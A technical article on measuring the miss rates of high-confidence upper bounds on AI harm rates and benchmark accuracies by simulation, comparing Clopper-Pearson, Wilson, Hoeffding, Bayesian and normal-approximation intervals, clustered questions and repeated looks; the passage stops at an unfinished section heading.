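# Testing high-confidence bounds on model behaviour by simulation from a known population

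## High-confidence bounds and how their miss rate is measured

A high-confidence upper bound is a number that an evaluator calculates from a sample so that it usually lies above a quantity nobody can observe directly. In tests of AI systems, that quantity is often the harm rate, which is the true probability that a system responds to a prompt (the text a user sends it) with some unwanted behaviour, such as giving usable instructions for a fraud. An evaluator might run the system on 100 prompts, count the harmful outputs and report a harm rate below 3% with 95% confidence. The 95% describes how reliable the calculation behind the 3% is, so the evaluator can check it without running the system. To do this, the evaluator simulates many datasets from a source with a known harm rate, applies the calculation to each one, and counts how often the bound falls below the known rate.

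Two 2026 papers apply bounds of this kind to language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, build filters against malicious requests from general-purpose language models. They try different standing instructions for the model and keep only those for which an upper bound on the share of missed attacks is below a limit the user has set. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound the probability that a language model answers one fixed prompt harmfully.

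Both groups use the same formula, which dates from 1934, but the randomness in their data has different sources. Jawad and colleagues' filter always gives the same verdict on the same request, so the randomness comes from which attacks arrive. Nazeri and colleagues keep the prompt fixed, so it comes from the model's random sampling of each next piece of text. The two groups are therefore studying different populations, in the statistical sense of the full probability distribution that generates the data, and a low bound for one is no evidence about the other.

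### What the 95% refers to

An upper bound is calculated by a rule, a fixed procedure that turns any dataset into a number. The true value is the quantity under study, calculated from the whole population rather than a sample. The rule misses on a dataset when the number it produces is below the true value. Its miss rate is the share of datasets on which it misses, and the allowed miss rate, δ, is the largest share the evaluator will tolerate. "95% confidence" means δ = 5%. A rule is valid if its miss rate is at most δ, and conservative if its miss rate is far below δ. Much of the literature instead reports coverage, which is one minus the miss rate. For a two-sided interval, coverage is the share of datasets whose interval contains the true value.

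The 5% miss rate is a property of the rule over many datasets. Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, set their limits so that the true value lies within them in a specified percentage of repeated samples. Once an evaluator has computed a bound of 2.95% from one dataset, the harm rate is either below it or not. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists as a misreading the belief that a 95% probability still applies to a single computed interval. Saying that a particular bound has a 95% probability of being right requires a further assumption about which harm rates were plausible before the data came in (a prior distribution, in Bayesian statistics).

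This distinction matters when developers choose which results to publish. Suppose a developer evaluates many models on 100 prompts each, and every model has a harm rate of exactly 3%. About one evaluation in 21 will find no harmful output, and the standard exact rule will then give a bound of 2.95%. If the developer publishes only these results, every published bound is false. The rule is still valid because it missed on fewer than 5% of all the datasets, but δ does not cover the later selection of results.

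The long run can also consist of different evaluations. An evaluator who applies valid rules with δ = 5% to a thousand unrelated models, with independent data for each, can expect at most about 50 false bounds, whatever the harm rates are.

### The test step by step

A simulation measures the miss rate as follows.

1. Specify a population completely, down to the probability of every possible observation.
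2. Compute the true value from that specification.
3. Draw a dataset of n observations from the population, with n equal to the size the rule will face in practice.
4. Apply the rule to the dataset, without letting it use anything from steps 1 and 2 that a real evaluator would not know.
5. Record a miss if the bound is below the true value.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there are B trials, a trial being one simulated dataset together with everything computed from it.
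7. Divide the number of misses by B and compare the result with δ.

The population may be as simple as a biased coin, or it may have structure. For example, if 90% of prompts are ordinary requests with a 0.5% chance of a harmful output, and 10% are adversarial with a 15% chance, the true overall rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 15% = 1.95%. The experimenter knows this rate because they chose the proportions and rates that produce it. The literature calls such a population known or synthetic, but "synthetic" here does not mean written by a language model. In *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, Hou and Wang (2026) distinguish statistical simulation, which starts from a specified process and is used to check an estimator, from model-written survey answers, which stand in for human answers and may differ from them in ways that no amount of repetition reduces.

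Step 2 can be hard when the population is complicated, because the quantity of interest may not be one of the parameters that define it, and there may be no formula for calculating it. Morris, White and Crowther (2019), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, a tutorial for medical statisticians, recommend estimating the quantity once from a simulated dataset so large that the estimate's error is negligible, using random numbers that do not overlap with those in the main run. In a sample of 100 articles from one 2015 journal volume, they found 74 simulation studies that had a true value of some kind. The value was known in 57 of these and estimated in nine, and in the other eight they could not tell which.

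One shortcut is to draw with replacement from a real dataset, which makes that dataset the population and its observed rate the true value. If the real evaluation found no harmful output, every resampled dataset also contains none, the true value is zero, and no non-negative upper bound can miss.

Several of the tutorial's warnings concern code. Each trial needs fresh random numbers, but some software resets its random-number generator internally. The trials are then near copies of one another, and B no longer counts independent trials. Morris and colleagues advise setting the generator's seed once, at the start, and storing its state before each trial so that the experimenter can rerun an odd one. They also suggest including a method whose behaviour is already known, since a wrong answer for that method reveals a bug, and counting the trials in which a method returns nothing. Returning nothing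 is rare for a plain bound but routine for training algorithms that test their own output and may not return a model. For those algorithms, the experimenter counts returned models that break the limit instead of bounds that fall too low.

### Three bounds on 100 prompts

For yes/no outcomes the miss rate needs no simulation. If the prompts are independent draws, the number of harmful outputs k follows a binomial distribution, the one that governs the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. A rule that looks only at k can produce at most n + 1 different bounds. One lists them, marks those below the harm rate p, and adds up the probabilities of the marked counts:

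miss rate at p = sum of C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k whose bound is below p,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, give the same sum for coverage. Take n = 100 and δ = 5%, and compare three rules.

The **normal approximation** is the textbook method. Its one-sided upper bound is p̂ + 1.645 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ = k/n is the observed rate. The number 1.645 cuts off the top 5% of a bell curve, and the square root estimates how much p̂ varies between datasets. When k = 0, the estimated variation is zero, so the bound is zero too. One harmful output in a dataset of 100 gives a bound of 2.64%. At a harm rate of 2%, the bound therefore misses exactly when the dataset contains no harmful output, which has probability 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 13.3%, compared with the nominal 5%.

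**The Clopper-Pearson bound.** After k harmful outputs in a sample of n, the bound is the harm rate U at which k or fewer harmful outputs would occur with probability δ. For k = 0, this means (1 − U)ⁿ = δ, so with n = 100 and δ = 0.05, U = 1 − δ^(1/n) = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 2.95%. Evaluators often approximate this as 3/n. Larger k has no such simple formula, so software computes the bound as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, the form that Jawad and colleagues use. One harmful output gives 4.66%, and two give 6.16%. Nazeri and colleagues also want a lower limit, so they use δ/2 on each side, which raises the upper bound for 100 outputs with none harmful from 2.95% to 3.62%. Readers who compare bounds from different papers therefore have to check which convention each one follows.

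The rule's bound is always at least 2.95%, so it never misses when the true harm rate is 2%. When the true rate is 3%, it misses if k = 0, which has probability 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.8%.

The rule is also valid at every other harm rate, because the probability of seeing k or fewer harmful outputs falls as the harm rate rises. The bound for k is therefore below the true harm rate p exactly when the probability of k or fewer harmful outputs at p is below δ. If k* is the largest count for which this holds, the rule misses only when the dataset contains k* or fewer harmful outputs, and the probability of that is below δ.

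**Hoeffding's bound.** Under Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that an average of n independent values between 0 and 1 falls short of its true mean by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which the rule adds to the observed rate. For n = 100 and δ = 5%, the margin is 12.2 percentage points whatever the data. The bound is therefore at least 12.2%, so it never misses when the true rate is 2% or 3%.

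The exact miss rates for a wider set of populations, all with n = 100 and δ = 5%, are these:

| Harm rate | Normal approximation | Clopper-Pearson | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 36.6% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 13.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | 19.5% | 4.8% | 0 |
| 4% | 8.7% | 1.7% | 0 |
| 5% | 11.8% | 3.7% | 0 |
| 10% | 11.7% | 2.4% | 0 |
| 20% | 8.0% | 4.7% | 0.03% |

A simulation would reproduce these figures up to random error. In 2,000 trials at a harm rate of 2%, the normal approximation should miss about 265 times, give or take 15. Simulation becomes necessary when the rule uses the data in a way that the binomial sum can't account for, such as choosing among many candidate models before bounding one of them. Even then, the Clopper-Pearson row at 3% is a useful check on the code, because the simulated miss rate has to be near 4.8%.

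### The miss rate depends on the population

A test needs a grid of populations because the miss rate depends on the population, and a bound is valid only if its miss rate stays within the allowed limit for all of them. An experimenter who tried only a harm rate of 2% would find no misses for Clopper-Pearson or Hoeffding and might conclude that the two rules are equally cautious. At 3%, the miss rate for Clopper-Pearson is almost at the limit.

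The miss rates in the table's columns jump because the count of harmful outputs is discrete. When the harm rate is just above 2.95%, the Clopper-Pearson bound misses on very nearly 5% of datasets. As the harm rate rises from there, datasets with no harmful outputs become rarer and the miss rate falls. Once the harm rate passes 4.66%, datasets with one harmful output also become misses, and the miss rate jumps back to 5%. The worst populations therefore have harm rates just above the values that the bound can take, so the grid should include points right above those values when they are known.

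*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) uses this jaggedness as its main argument against the normal approximation. The paper computes coverage directly, without simulation, on grids of up to 2,000 values of p. For the two-sided 95% interval with n = 100, coverage is 95.2% at p = 10.6% and 91.1% at p = 10.7%. It drops because the interval for a dataset with six events ends at 10.65%, so it includes 10.6% but not 10.7%. Coverage can also drop when n increases, for the same reason. At p = 0.5%, it rises to 94.5% as n grows to 591, then falls to 79.2% at n = 592, where the interval for one event no longer reaches 0.5%.

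The normal approximation does worst on rare events, and harmful outputs are usually rare. Brown and colleagues note that for any fixed sample size n, the interval's coverage falls to zero as the event's probability p approaches zero. McGrath and Burke report that the two-sided 95% interval has 45.2% coverage for an event with probability 0.1% and about 600 observations. About 55% of such datasets contain no events, and for these the interval shrinks to the single point zero.

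Textbooks try to avoid the problem by setting conditions, for instance that the expected number of events, np, be at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues show that under the condition np ≥ 5, the worst coverage is still 87.5% or lower even as n grows without limit. In the table, 100 prompts at a harm rate of 10% satisfy the stricter condition, and the one-sided bound still misses 11.7% of the time. An evaluator also cannot check a condition on p without knowing p, the quantity the evaluation is meant to estimate.

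An evaluator who runs simulations over a grid of true values should report the miss rate at each one. Morris and colleagues advise against averaging performance over different true values, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, average over accuracies drawn at random. A rule that misses 10% of the time in half of the populations and never in the others has an average miss rate of 5%, which understates the miss rate for an evaluator whose model belongs to the first half.

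The grid should usually vary the sample size n too. If the observed rate is biased, for example because a grader misses a fixed share of harmful outputs, collecting more data tightens the bound around the wrong number. Morris and colleagues describe how, for confidence intervals in general, coverage under a constant bias gets worse as the sample grows. A rule with this problem can pass a test run only at small n, because the margin for random error is still wide enough to cover the bias.

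### A bound can pass by being too wide

A rule that always sets the bound at 100% never misses, so it passes the test on every population, but it is useless. Hoeffding's bound has the same problem to a lesser degree. At a harm rate of 2%, the average bound over all datasets of 100 prompts is 4.1% for the normal approximation, 6.1% for Clopper-Pearson and 14.2% for Hoeffding. An evaluator who sees no harmful output can report a harm rate below 3% after 99 prompts with Clopper-Pearson, but needs 1,665 with Hoeffding.

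A reported miss rate should therefore come with a measure of width. McGrath and Burke argue that width should be judged relative to the true value, since a margin of five percentage points can be acceptable for a probability of 10% but is far too large for one of 0.1%. They recommend a margin of error between a tenth and a half of the probability. By that standard, 100 prompts are far too few for a 2% harm rate, because the average Clopper-Pearson bound exceeds the true rate by about twice that rate. They calculate that for p = 1% and a relative margin of 0.4, the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval needs about 3,300 observations and the normal approximation about 2,400.

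Hoeffding's bound is still useful because it holds for any independent scores between 0 and 1, including graded severity ratings, while Clopper-Pearson needs yes/no outcomes. For yes/no outcomes, Hoeffding's bound is much looser than necessary. Even at a harm rate of 50%, where the counts vary most, it misses only about 0.6% of the time with n = 100.

Statisticians have long disagreed about whether Clopper-Pearson intervals are too wide. Brown and colleagues call them "wastefully conservative" and recommend intervals whose coverage stays close to 95%, sometimes a little above and sometimes a little below. One of these is the Wilson interval, which uses the normal formula but calculates the variation from each candidate value of p instead of from the estimate. Bowyer and colleagues also prefer it to Clopper-Pearson for language-model benchmarks. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals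 for a binomial proportion (2013)* gives the case for exact intervals such as Clopper-Pearson, noting that their coverage never falls below the stated level and that some regulators insist on them for this reason.

The case for Clopper-Pearson looks stronger for a one-sided safety bound than the general literature suggests. With δ = 5%, the one-sided Wilson bound is 2.63% after 100 clean prompts, so at a harm rate of 2.7% it misses 6.5% of the time. That modest excess over 5% is tolerable in an error bar that can be wrong in either direction, but every miss of a safety bound understates the harm rate.

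There is also less waste to recover than the phrase implies. If a rule uses only the count of harmful outputs, and its bound never falls as that count rises, it cannot give a lower bound than one-sided Clopper-Pearson at any count and remain valid for every harm rate. Suppose it did give a lower bound for some count k. At any harm rate between the two bounds, the rule would miss whenever the dataset contained k or fewer harmful outputs. Because that harm rate is below the Clopper-Pearson bound, the probability of a miss would be greater than δ, making the rule invalid. Brown and colleagues do mention better exact methods, but they are discussing two-sided intervals, where a method can gain by dividing the allowed misses unequally between the sides.

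The formula still assumes independent draws from one population. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, the binomial distribution is unusual among statistical models in that one can often be sure it describes the data accurately. For prompts, this depends on how the evaluator collected them. A hundred rewordings of five base requests are not a hundred independent draws, so the formula is not exact for them.

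### The error of the test itself

A simulated miss rate is an estimate. Another run with different random numbers would give a slightly different figure, and the size of that variation follows from the same binomial reasoning as before, since B trials with a miss rate m are B tosses of a biased coin. The standard error, the typical distance between the simulated miss rate and the real one, is

√(m(1 − m)/B).

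When the true miss rate m is 5%, the standard error of the observed miss rate is 0.5 percentage points for B = 2,000 trials and 2.2 points for B = 100. An observed miss rate of 7% in 100 trials is consistent with a true rate of 5%. In 2,000 trials, 7% is four standard errors above 5%, so the rule is almost certainly invalid on that population.

The formula can be rearranged to give the number of trials needed for a chosen precision. For 95% coverage and a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, Morris and colleagues calculate 0.95 × 0.05/0.005² = 1,900 trials. If the miss rate could be anything, the worst case is 50%, which requires 10,000 trials for the same precision. *Comparing variable and feature selection strategies for prediction*, a protocol for a simulation study on transplant data, uses this method to set the number of trials at 1,500, which gives a standard error of about 0.6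 percentage points.

Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found that 93 did not mention the simulation error of their results. Only four of the 87 that stated the number of trials gave a reason for it. The usual choices were 500 and 1,000 trials, which give standard errors of 1.0 and 0.7 percentage points at a 5% miss rate.

The formula fails when the simulation produces no misses, because m = 0 gives a standard error of zero. The normal approximation has the same problem with 100 clean prompts, and the remedy is the same. With zero misses in B trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/B). This is 0.15% for 2,000 trials, 2.95% for 100, and 9.5% for 30, which may be all a laboratory can run when every trial involves training a model. The limit is below 5% only with 59 or more trials, so a shorter run without misses cannot establish, at this confidence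 level, that a rule with δ = 5% is valid even on the one population tested.

Detecting a rule that is slightly wrong takes many more trials than detecting one that is badly wrong. Suppose the real miss rate is 7% where 5% is allowed. To have an 80% chance of detecting the excess, and at most a 5% chance of rejecting a rule that misses exactly 5% of the time, the experimenter needs about 820 trials and rejects the rule if more than 51 of them miss. About 150 trials are enough if the real miss rate is 10%, but roughly 3,100 are needed if it is 6%.

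These figures apply to a single population, but a grid contains many. A rule whose miss rate is exactly 5% at each of 20 grid points will, on average, fail such a check at one of them by chance. When the measured miss rate is a little high at one point, it is sensible to rerun that point with new random numbers and a larger B. The rerun usually requires only computing time, and a real excess will show up again.

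## Simulated language-model benchmarks with few questions

Many language-model benchmarks are short. The AIME mathematics exam has 15 problems, MLE-bench has 75 machine-learning competitions, and LiveBench averages 55 questions per task. A model's accuracy on so few questions has a wide margin of error, and developers who report one mostly calculate it with the normal approximation. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small benchmarks with known accuracies to measure how often the intervals from this and other methods contain the true value.

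Correct answers and harmful outputs are both yes/no outcomes, so the same formulas apply to both. However, the findings may not carry over to safety bounds, because the experiment averages over all possible accuracies and safety bounds concern rates near zero.

### 80,000 datasets

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in total. They computed two-sided intervals for every dataset at 100 nominal confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, then averaged the coverage over the 100 accuracies. Five repeats with new random seeds gave standard errors of about a tenth of a percentage point or less.

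They compared five intervals, including Clopper-Pearson and the normal approximation, which they name after the central limit theorem behind it. Another is the bootstrap, which resamples the observed answers with replacement, here 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the resampled accuracies.

The Wilson interval contains every accuracy p that is close enough to the observed accuracy p̂ to satisfy

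|p̂ − p| ≤ z · √(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval.

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in p, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

If the model gets every question wrong, the interval runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²).

The Bayesian interval comes from the Beta-Bernoulli model, which starts with a prior distribution over accuracies, here uniform. After k correct answers out of n, the updated distribution (the posterior) is a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, and the interval is its middle 95%.

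With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval from the normal approximation had 92.5% coverage, and its coverage was much lower with fewer questions. The bootstrap interval's coverage was also below its nominal level. Clopper-Pearson coverage was above the nominal level, and the Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to nominal coverage at every size.

Much of the normal approximation's failure comes from datasets in which the model gets everything right or everything wrong. The interval then has zero width and never contains the true accuracy. When the true accuracy is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, every number of correct answers from 0 to n is equally likely, so these datasets make up 2/(n + 1) of the total, which is half with 3 questions and about 2% with 100.

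The Bayesian interval was guaranteed to have 95% coverage on average because the experimenters drew the true accuracies from the prior that the method assumes. Among simulated datasets with the same count k, the true accuracies therefore follow the posterior for k, and the interval contains 95% of that posterior by construction. A result close to 95% shows that the code works, but it is no evidence about how the interval performs on models whose accuracies follow a different distribution.

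The more informative runs are in the paper's appendix, where the method keeps its uniform prior but the accuracies are drawn from other distributions, centred on 17%, 50% and 83%. In these runs the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small datasets but improved quickly with more questions. The paper reports much the same behaviour when the accuracy is fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%.

### Questions that share a difficulty

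In a reading-comprehension benchmark, several questions may share a passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage tends to get all of them wrong. Bowyer and colleagues simulated this by giving each cluster of questions its own accuracy. They drew a true overall accuracy θ from the uniform distribution and a concentration d from an exponential distribution with mean 1. They then drew each cluster's accuracy from a beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ), which has mean θ. The correlation between two answers in the same cluster is 1/(1 + d), so it is above 0.59 in half of the simulated benchmarks.

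The usual remedy is a clustered standard error. It adds to the ordinary variance a term for each pair of questions in the same cluster:

SE² = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) · sum of (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ) over all such pairs,

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ȳ is the average. This still fell short of nominal coverage on small datasets. It has to estimate the variation between clusters from the few clusters in the data, and it tends to underestimate it. It also keeps the normal formula, so a perfect score still gives an interval of zero width.

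Only a Bayesian model that accounts for clusters reached the right coverage across sample sizes. It assumed the same distributions that generated the data, so here too the main result followed from the simulation's design. Coverage stayed close to ideal when the overall accuracy was changed, but even the runs with fixed accuracies drew d from the distribution that the model assumes. The simulations therefore don't show that coverage would hold for an evaluator whose questions are more or less alike than that distribution implies.

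Later work on real benchmark results points to the same problem. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template yields many variants with different names and numbers. Qiu treated a small model's results on the whole set as the population and repeatedly drew 100 problems from it. Ordinary 95% intervals had 99% coverage when the problems came from 100 templates, but 51% when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Resampling whole templates raised coverage in the ten-template case to 85%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, resampling whole code repositories had 0% coverage when all 40 tasks came from one repository, because every resample was identical.

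Qiu corrects for clustering by estimating the within-cluster correlation ρ from separate pilot data and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of questions per cluster. This brought coverage on the concentrated designs to between 93% and 98%. It did not work for pass@16 (the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds), where coverage with ten templates was 76%.

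Bowyer and colleagues wrote that they knew of no readily available frequentist method (one that needs no prior) for such clustered data. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) tests one that divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the cluster size and ρ is the correlation within clusters, reduces it further when there are few clusters, and puts the result into the Wilson formula. In simulations with 5 to 50 people who each wrote about 3 or 30 texts, coverage was around 95%. However, ρ was only about 0.1, far weaker than in Bowyer and colleagues' population or among Qiu's templates.

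Suppose a safety evaluator writes ten variants of each of ten harmful requests and, in the extreme case, the model always treats the variants of a request alike. The 100 outputs then amount to ten independent draws. If the harm rate is 3%, all 100 outputs are harmless with probability 0.97¹⁰ = 74%, and applying Clopper-Pearson to 100 prompts then gives an upper bound of 2.95%, which is below the true rate. The valid bound for ten clean draws is 25.9%. The evaluator can't detect this error from the data, because 100 harmless outputs show no variation from which to estimate ρ. The estimate has to come from pilot data, as Qiu proposes, or from a prior.

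### Comparing two models

Bowyer and colleagues ran two further experiments on comparisons between models. One estimated the difference between the accuracies of two models that answer independently, or the ratio of their odds of success. On small datasets, the normal approximation gave intervals for the difference with coverage far below the nominal level, and it gives no direct interval for the odds ratio. Fisher's exact method, the counterpart of Clopper-Pearson for odds ratios, was so conservative that 43.5% of its intervals were infinitely wide with three questions and 1.9% with 100.

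In the other experiment, both models answer the same questions, so their results tend to be correlated. For each question, the authors drew two correlated normal values, one per model, and counted a model as correct if its value was above zero. Every non-Bayesian method they tried fell well short on small datasets. But when they fixed the two accuracies at the same value, the paired normal interval did about as well as the Bayesian one.

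Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested a larger set of methods and prefers one that Bowyer and colleagues left out, the Bonett-Price interval, which is an adjusted normal interval for paired yes/no data. Over Arawjo's populations, its coverage averaged 97.9%, with a worst case of 91.7%, compared with 97.4% and 89.0% for the paired Bayesian method, and it ran about 80 times faster. The gap between the worst cases is weak evidence by itself, because each was estimated from 300 datasets and has a standard error of nearly two percentage points. Arawjo also reports that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 questions. The computation may be the cause, since it draws 10,000 candidate accuracies from the prior and weights them by how well they fit the data, and fewer of them fit as the number of questions grows.

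The last experiment concerns the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of relevant items that the model flags. The bootstrap intervals again contained the true score too rarely. The Bayesian intervals did not, though they were again tested on populations drawn from their own prior. Anglin corrects the bootstrap by adding one invented observation to each of the four combinations of true label and model label before resampling, which brings coverage to about 95% in almost all of the populations tested.

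### Average coverage can hide a bad population

A rule with 99% coverage on nine tenths of populations and 59% on the remaining tenth has average coverage of 95% (0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59%), although it misses 41% of the time on that tenth.

The Wilson interval shows a milder version of this. With three questions, its coverage averaged over a uniform distribution of accuracies is 95.6%. At a true accuracy of 6%, coverage is only 83.1%, because a single correct answer already puts the lower end of the interval at 6.1%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, a 2026 paper on evaluating computer-using agents, adopts Wilson intervals on the grounds that coverage is near nominal with as few as three runs, even when the observed success rate is close to 0 or 1. This claim holds for average coverage, but not for coverage at a true accuracy of 6%.

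The dispute over Clopper-Pearson intervals is partly about which standard an interval should meet. *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions* (Agresti and Min, 2001) gives the traditional definition, which requires at least nominal coverage at every value of the parameter. *Approximate is better than “exact” for interval estimation of binomial proportions* (Agresti and Coull, 1998) favours the Wilson interval because its coverage is close to nominal even in very small samples. *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion* (2021) defends a form of averaging because the true proportion and the sample size both vary between real experiments. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) objects that requiring only coverage "close" to nominal leaves unclear which of two methods is better.

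For error bars on benchmark accuracy, the case for Wilson is good. A reader who compares hundreds of scores cares about the average error, and Wilson does fairly well at fixed rates too. Arawjo tested 12 fixed pass rates from 2% to 98%, with up to 100 questions and 2,000 datasets per combination:

| Two-sided 95% interval | Average coverage | Worst coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 82.6% | 16.6% | 0.182 |
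| Bayesian, uniform prior | 94.9% | 81.0% | 0.209 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 0.209 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 0.230 |

Wilson intervals were about 9% narrower than Clopper-Pearson intervals, but their worst-case coverage was four points lower. The Bayesian approach is useful for a different reason: the same method works for clusters, paired models and F1 scores, and also gives the probability that one model is better than another. Bowyer and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on the prior.

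The average is harder to defend for safety bounds because the uniform distribution describes harm rates poorly. In half of its populations, the model produces harmful outputs more than half of the time. Only about three of the 100 simulated rates would be below 3%, and none of the alternative distributions in the appendix gives much probability to rates that low either.

### Misses above and below the truth

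A two-sided interval can miss the true rate by lying entirely above it or entirely below it. Coverage counts both kinds of miss, but for a harm rate only an interval that lies below is dangerous, because it understates the harm. In the Bayesian interval's worst case, with ten questions and a true rate of 2%, a single event puts the lower end at 2.3%, so the interval misses whenever at least one event occurs, which is 18.3% of the time. If the event is a harmful output, all these misses overstate the harm.

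One-sided bounds have to be tested separately. The one-sided Wilson bound, which uses z = 1.645, is 2.63% after 100 clean prompts, so it does worst when the true harm rate is just above that value. At a true rate of 2.64%, it misses on 0.9736¹⁰⁰ = 6.9% of datasets. Adding prompts lowers the worst miss rate after a clean result only slightly, from 9.1% with ten prompts to no less than 6.7% with any number, because the harm rate at which it occurs moves towards zero as the bound does.

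Bowyer and colleagues' experiment was very unlikely to detect this problem. For 100 prompts, the miss rate after a clean result exceeds 5% only for harm rates between 2.63% and 2.95%, and about three in four sets of 100 uniform draws contain no value in that range. Even if a set did contain one, 200 datasets would be too few to distinguish a miss rate of 6.9% from 5%. The two-sided 95% interval doesn't have this problem after 100 clean prompts, because its larger z puts the upper end at 3.70%, slightly above Clopper-Pearson's 3.62%. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors, reports zero failures in about 180 outputs as an interval from 0 to 2.1%. If the outputs are independent, that upper end can safely be read as a 97.5% bound. The problem arises when an evaluator switches to the one-sided 95% formula to get a lower number.

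Bayesian bounds depend heavily on the prior here. Brown and colleagues recommend, alongside Wilson, an interval based on the Jeffreys prior, which gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 1. These are the one-sided 95% bounds after 100 clean prompts, with the miss rate at a harm rate just above each:

| Rule | Upper bound | Miss rate just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 1.90% | 14.7% |
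| Wilson | 2.63% | 6.9% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 2.92% | 5.2% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 2.95% | 5.0% |

The uniform-prior bound is a better safety bound than Wilson, although its minimum coverage was much worse in Arawjo's two-sided test. It equals the Clopper-Pearson bound for a dataset with one additional harmless output, so with 100 prompts its miss rate stays below about 5.3% for all harm rates up to 10%. Clopper-Pearson keeps the miss rate to at most 5%, and its bound is only 0.03 percentage points higher when none of the 100 outputs is harmful.

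## Stopping an evaluation once the bound is low enough

The Clopper-Pearson guarantee assumes that the evaluator fixes the number of prompts before seeing any outputs. But evaluators often run a batch, check the bound, and run more prompts if it is still too high. This can raise the probability of certifying a bad model above δ, even if the bound is valid at each sample size, because every check gives the model another chance to pass by luck.

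### Three looks at one model

Suppose a model has a harm rate of exactly 3%, so any certificate that the rate is below 3% would be false. An evaluator who issues one as soon as the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound falls below 3% would do so after 99 prompts if none produced harmful output, after 157 if at most one did, or after 208 if at most two did.

| Prompts | Harmful outputs allowed | False certificates if this were the only look | False certificates first issued here |
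|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 4.90% | 4.9% |
| 157 | 1 | 4.91% | 2.6% |
| 208 | 2 | 4.97% | 1.8% |

The last column adds up to about 9.3%, nearly twice the allowed miss rate. Its first entry is 0.97⁹⁹. To pass at 157 prompts but not at 99, the model must produce exactly one harmful output among the first 99 and none in the next 58, which has probability 99 × 0.03 × 0.97¹⁵⁶. To pass only at 208, it must produce two harmful outputs in the first 157 and none in the next 51. At least one of the two must be in the first 99, since otherwise the model would have passed there. That leaves 10,593 pairs of positions, so the probability is 10,593 × 0.03² × 0.97²⁰⁶ = 1.8%.

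Looking after every prompt up to the 208th would not increase the error, because the three looks already come at the earliest points at which each count of harmful outputs passes. Testing beyond that does increase it, and the next chance to pass, at 257 prompts with three harmful outputs, raises the total to 10.6%. An evaluator who keeps testing until the model passes will eventually certify it with probability 1, although this can take extremely long. The excess error is concentrated near the limit. At a harm rate of 4%, an evaluator using the three looks issues a false certificate only 2.8% of the time.

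The same problem appears in simulations from other settings. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026), which covers certifying AI-proposed changes to formal specifications, repeatedly applied a fixed-sample exact test to candidates whose success rates were below the required threshold. The test accepted a candidate with an 89.0% success rate in 56 of 1,000 runs, and one with an 89.9% success rate in 190. In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026), checking an ordinary 95% normal interval after each batch falsely indicated a difference between equal systems in 16.38% of 10,000 simulations, compared with 2.5% for one planned look. The error grows faster when the evaluator also watches many quantities. *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (2026) followed 40 risk profiles whose true values lay exactly on a decision boundary. At least one interval excluded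 the boundary in 18.9% of runs with a single look and in 76.2% with 20 looks.

An evaluator who plans three looks can fix the rule by giving each a third of δ. The first look then requires 135 clean prompts instead of 99. If the number of looks is unlimited, the shares must shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds δ. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which is about evaluating explanations of how models work internally, gives the look after n observations a share of 6δ/(π²n²) and uses Hoeffding's inequality at each look. The resulting two-sided interval is valid at every n, but its upper end would fall below 3% only after about 12,800 clean prompts.

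Most of the extra observations are due to Hoeffding's inequality. In *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, a candidate with a 98% success rate needed a median of 1,461 observations under a Hoeffding rule that allows repeated looks, but 240 under an exact test that spreads δ over the looks. The invalid repeated test needed 54.

### Betting against a harm rate

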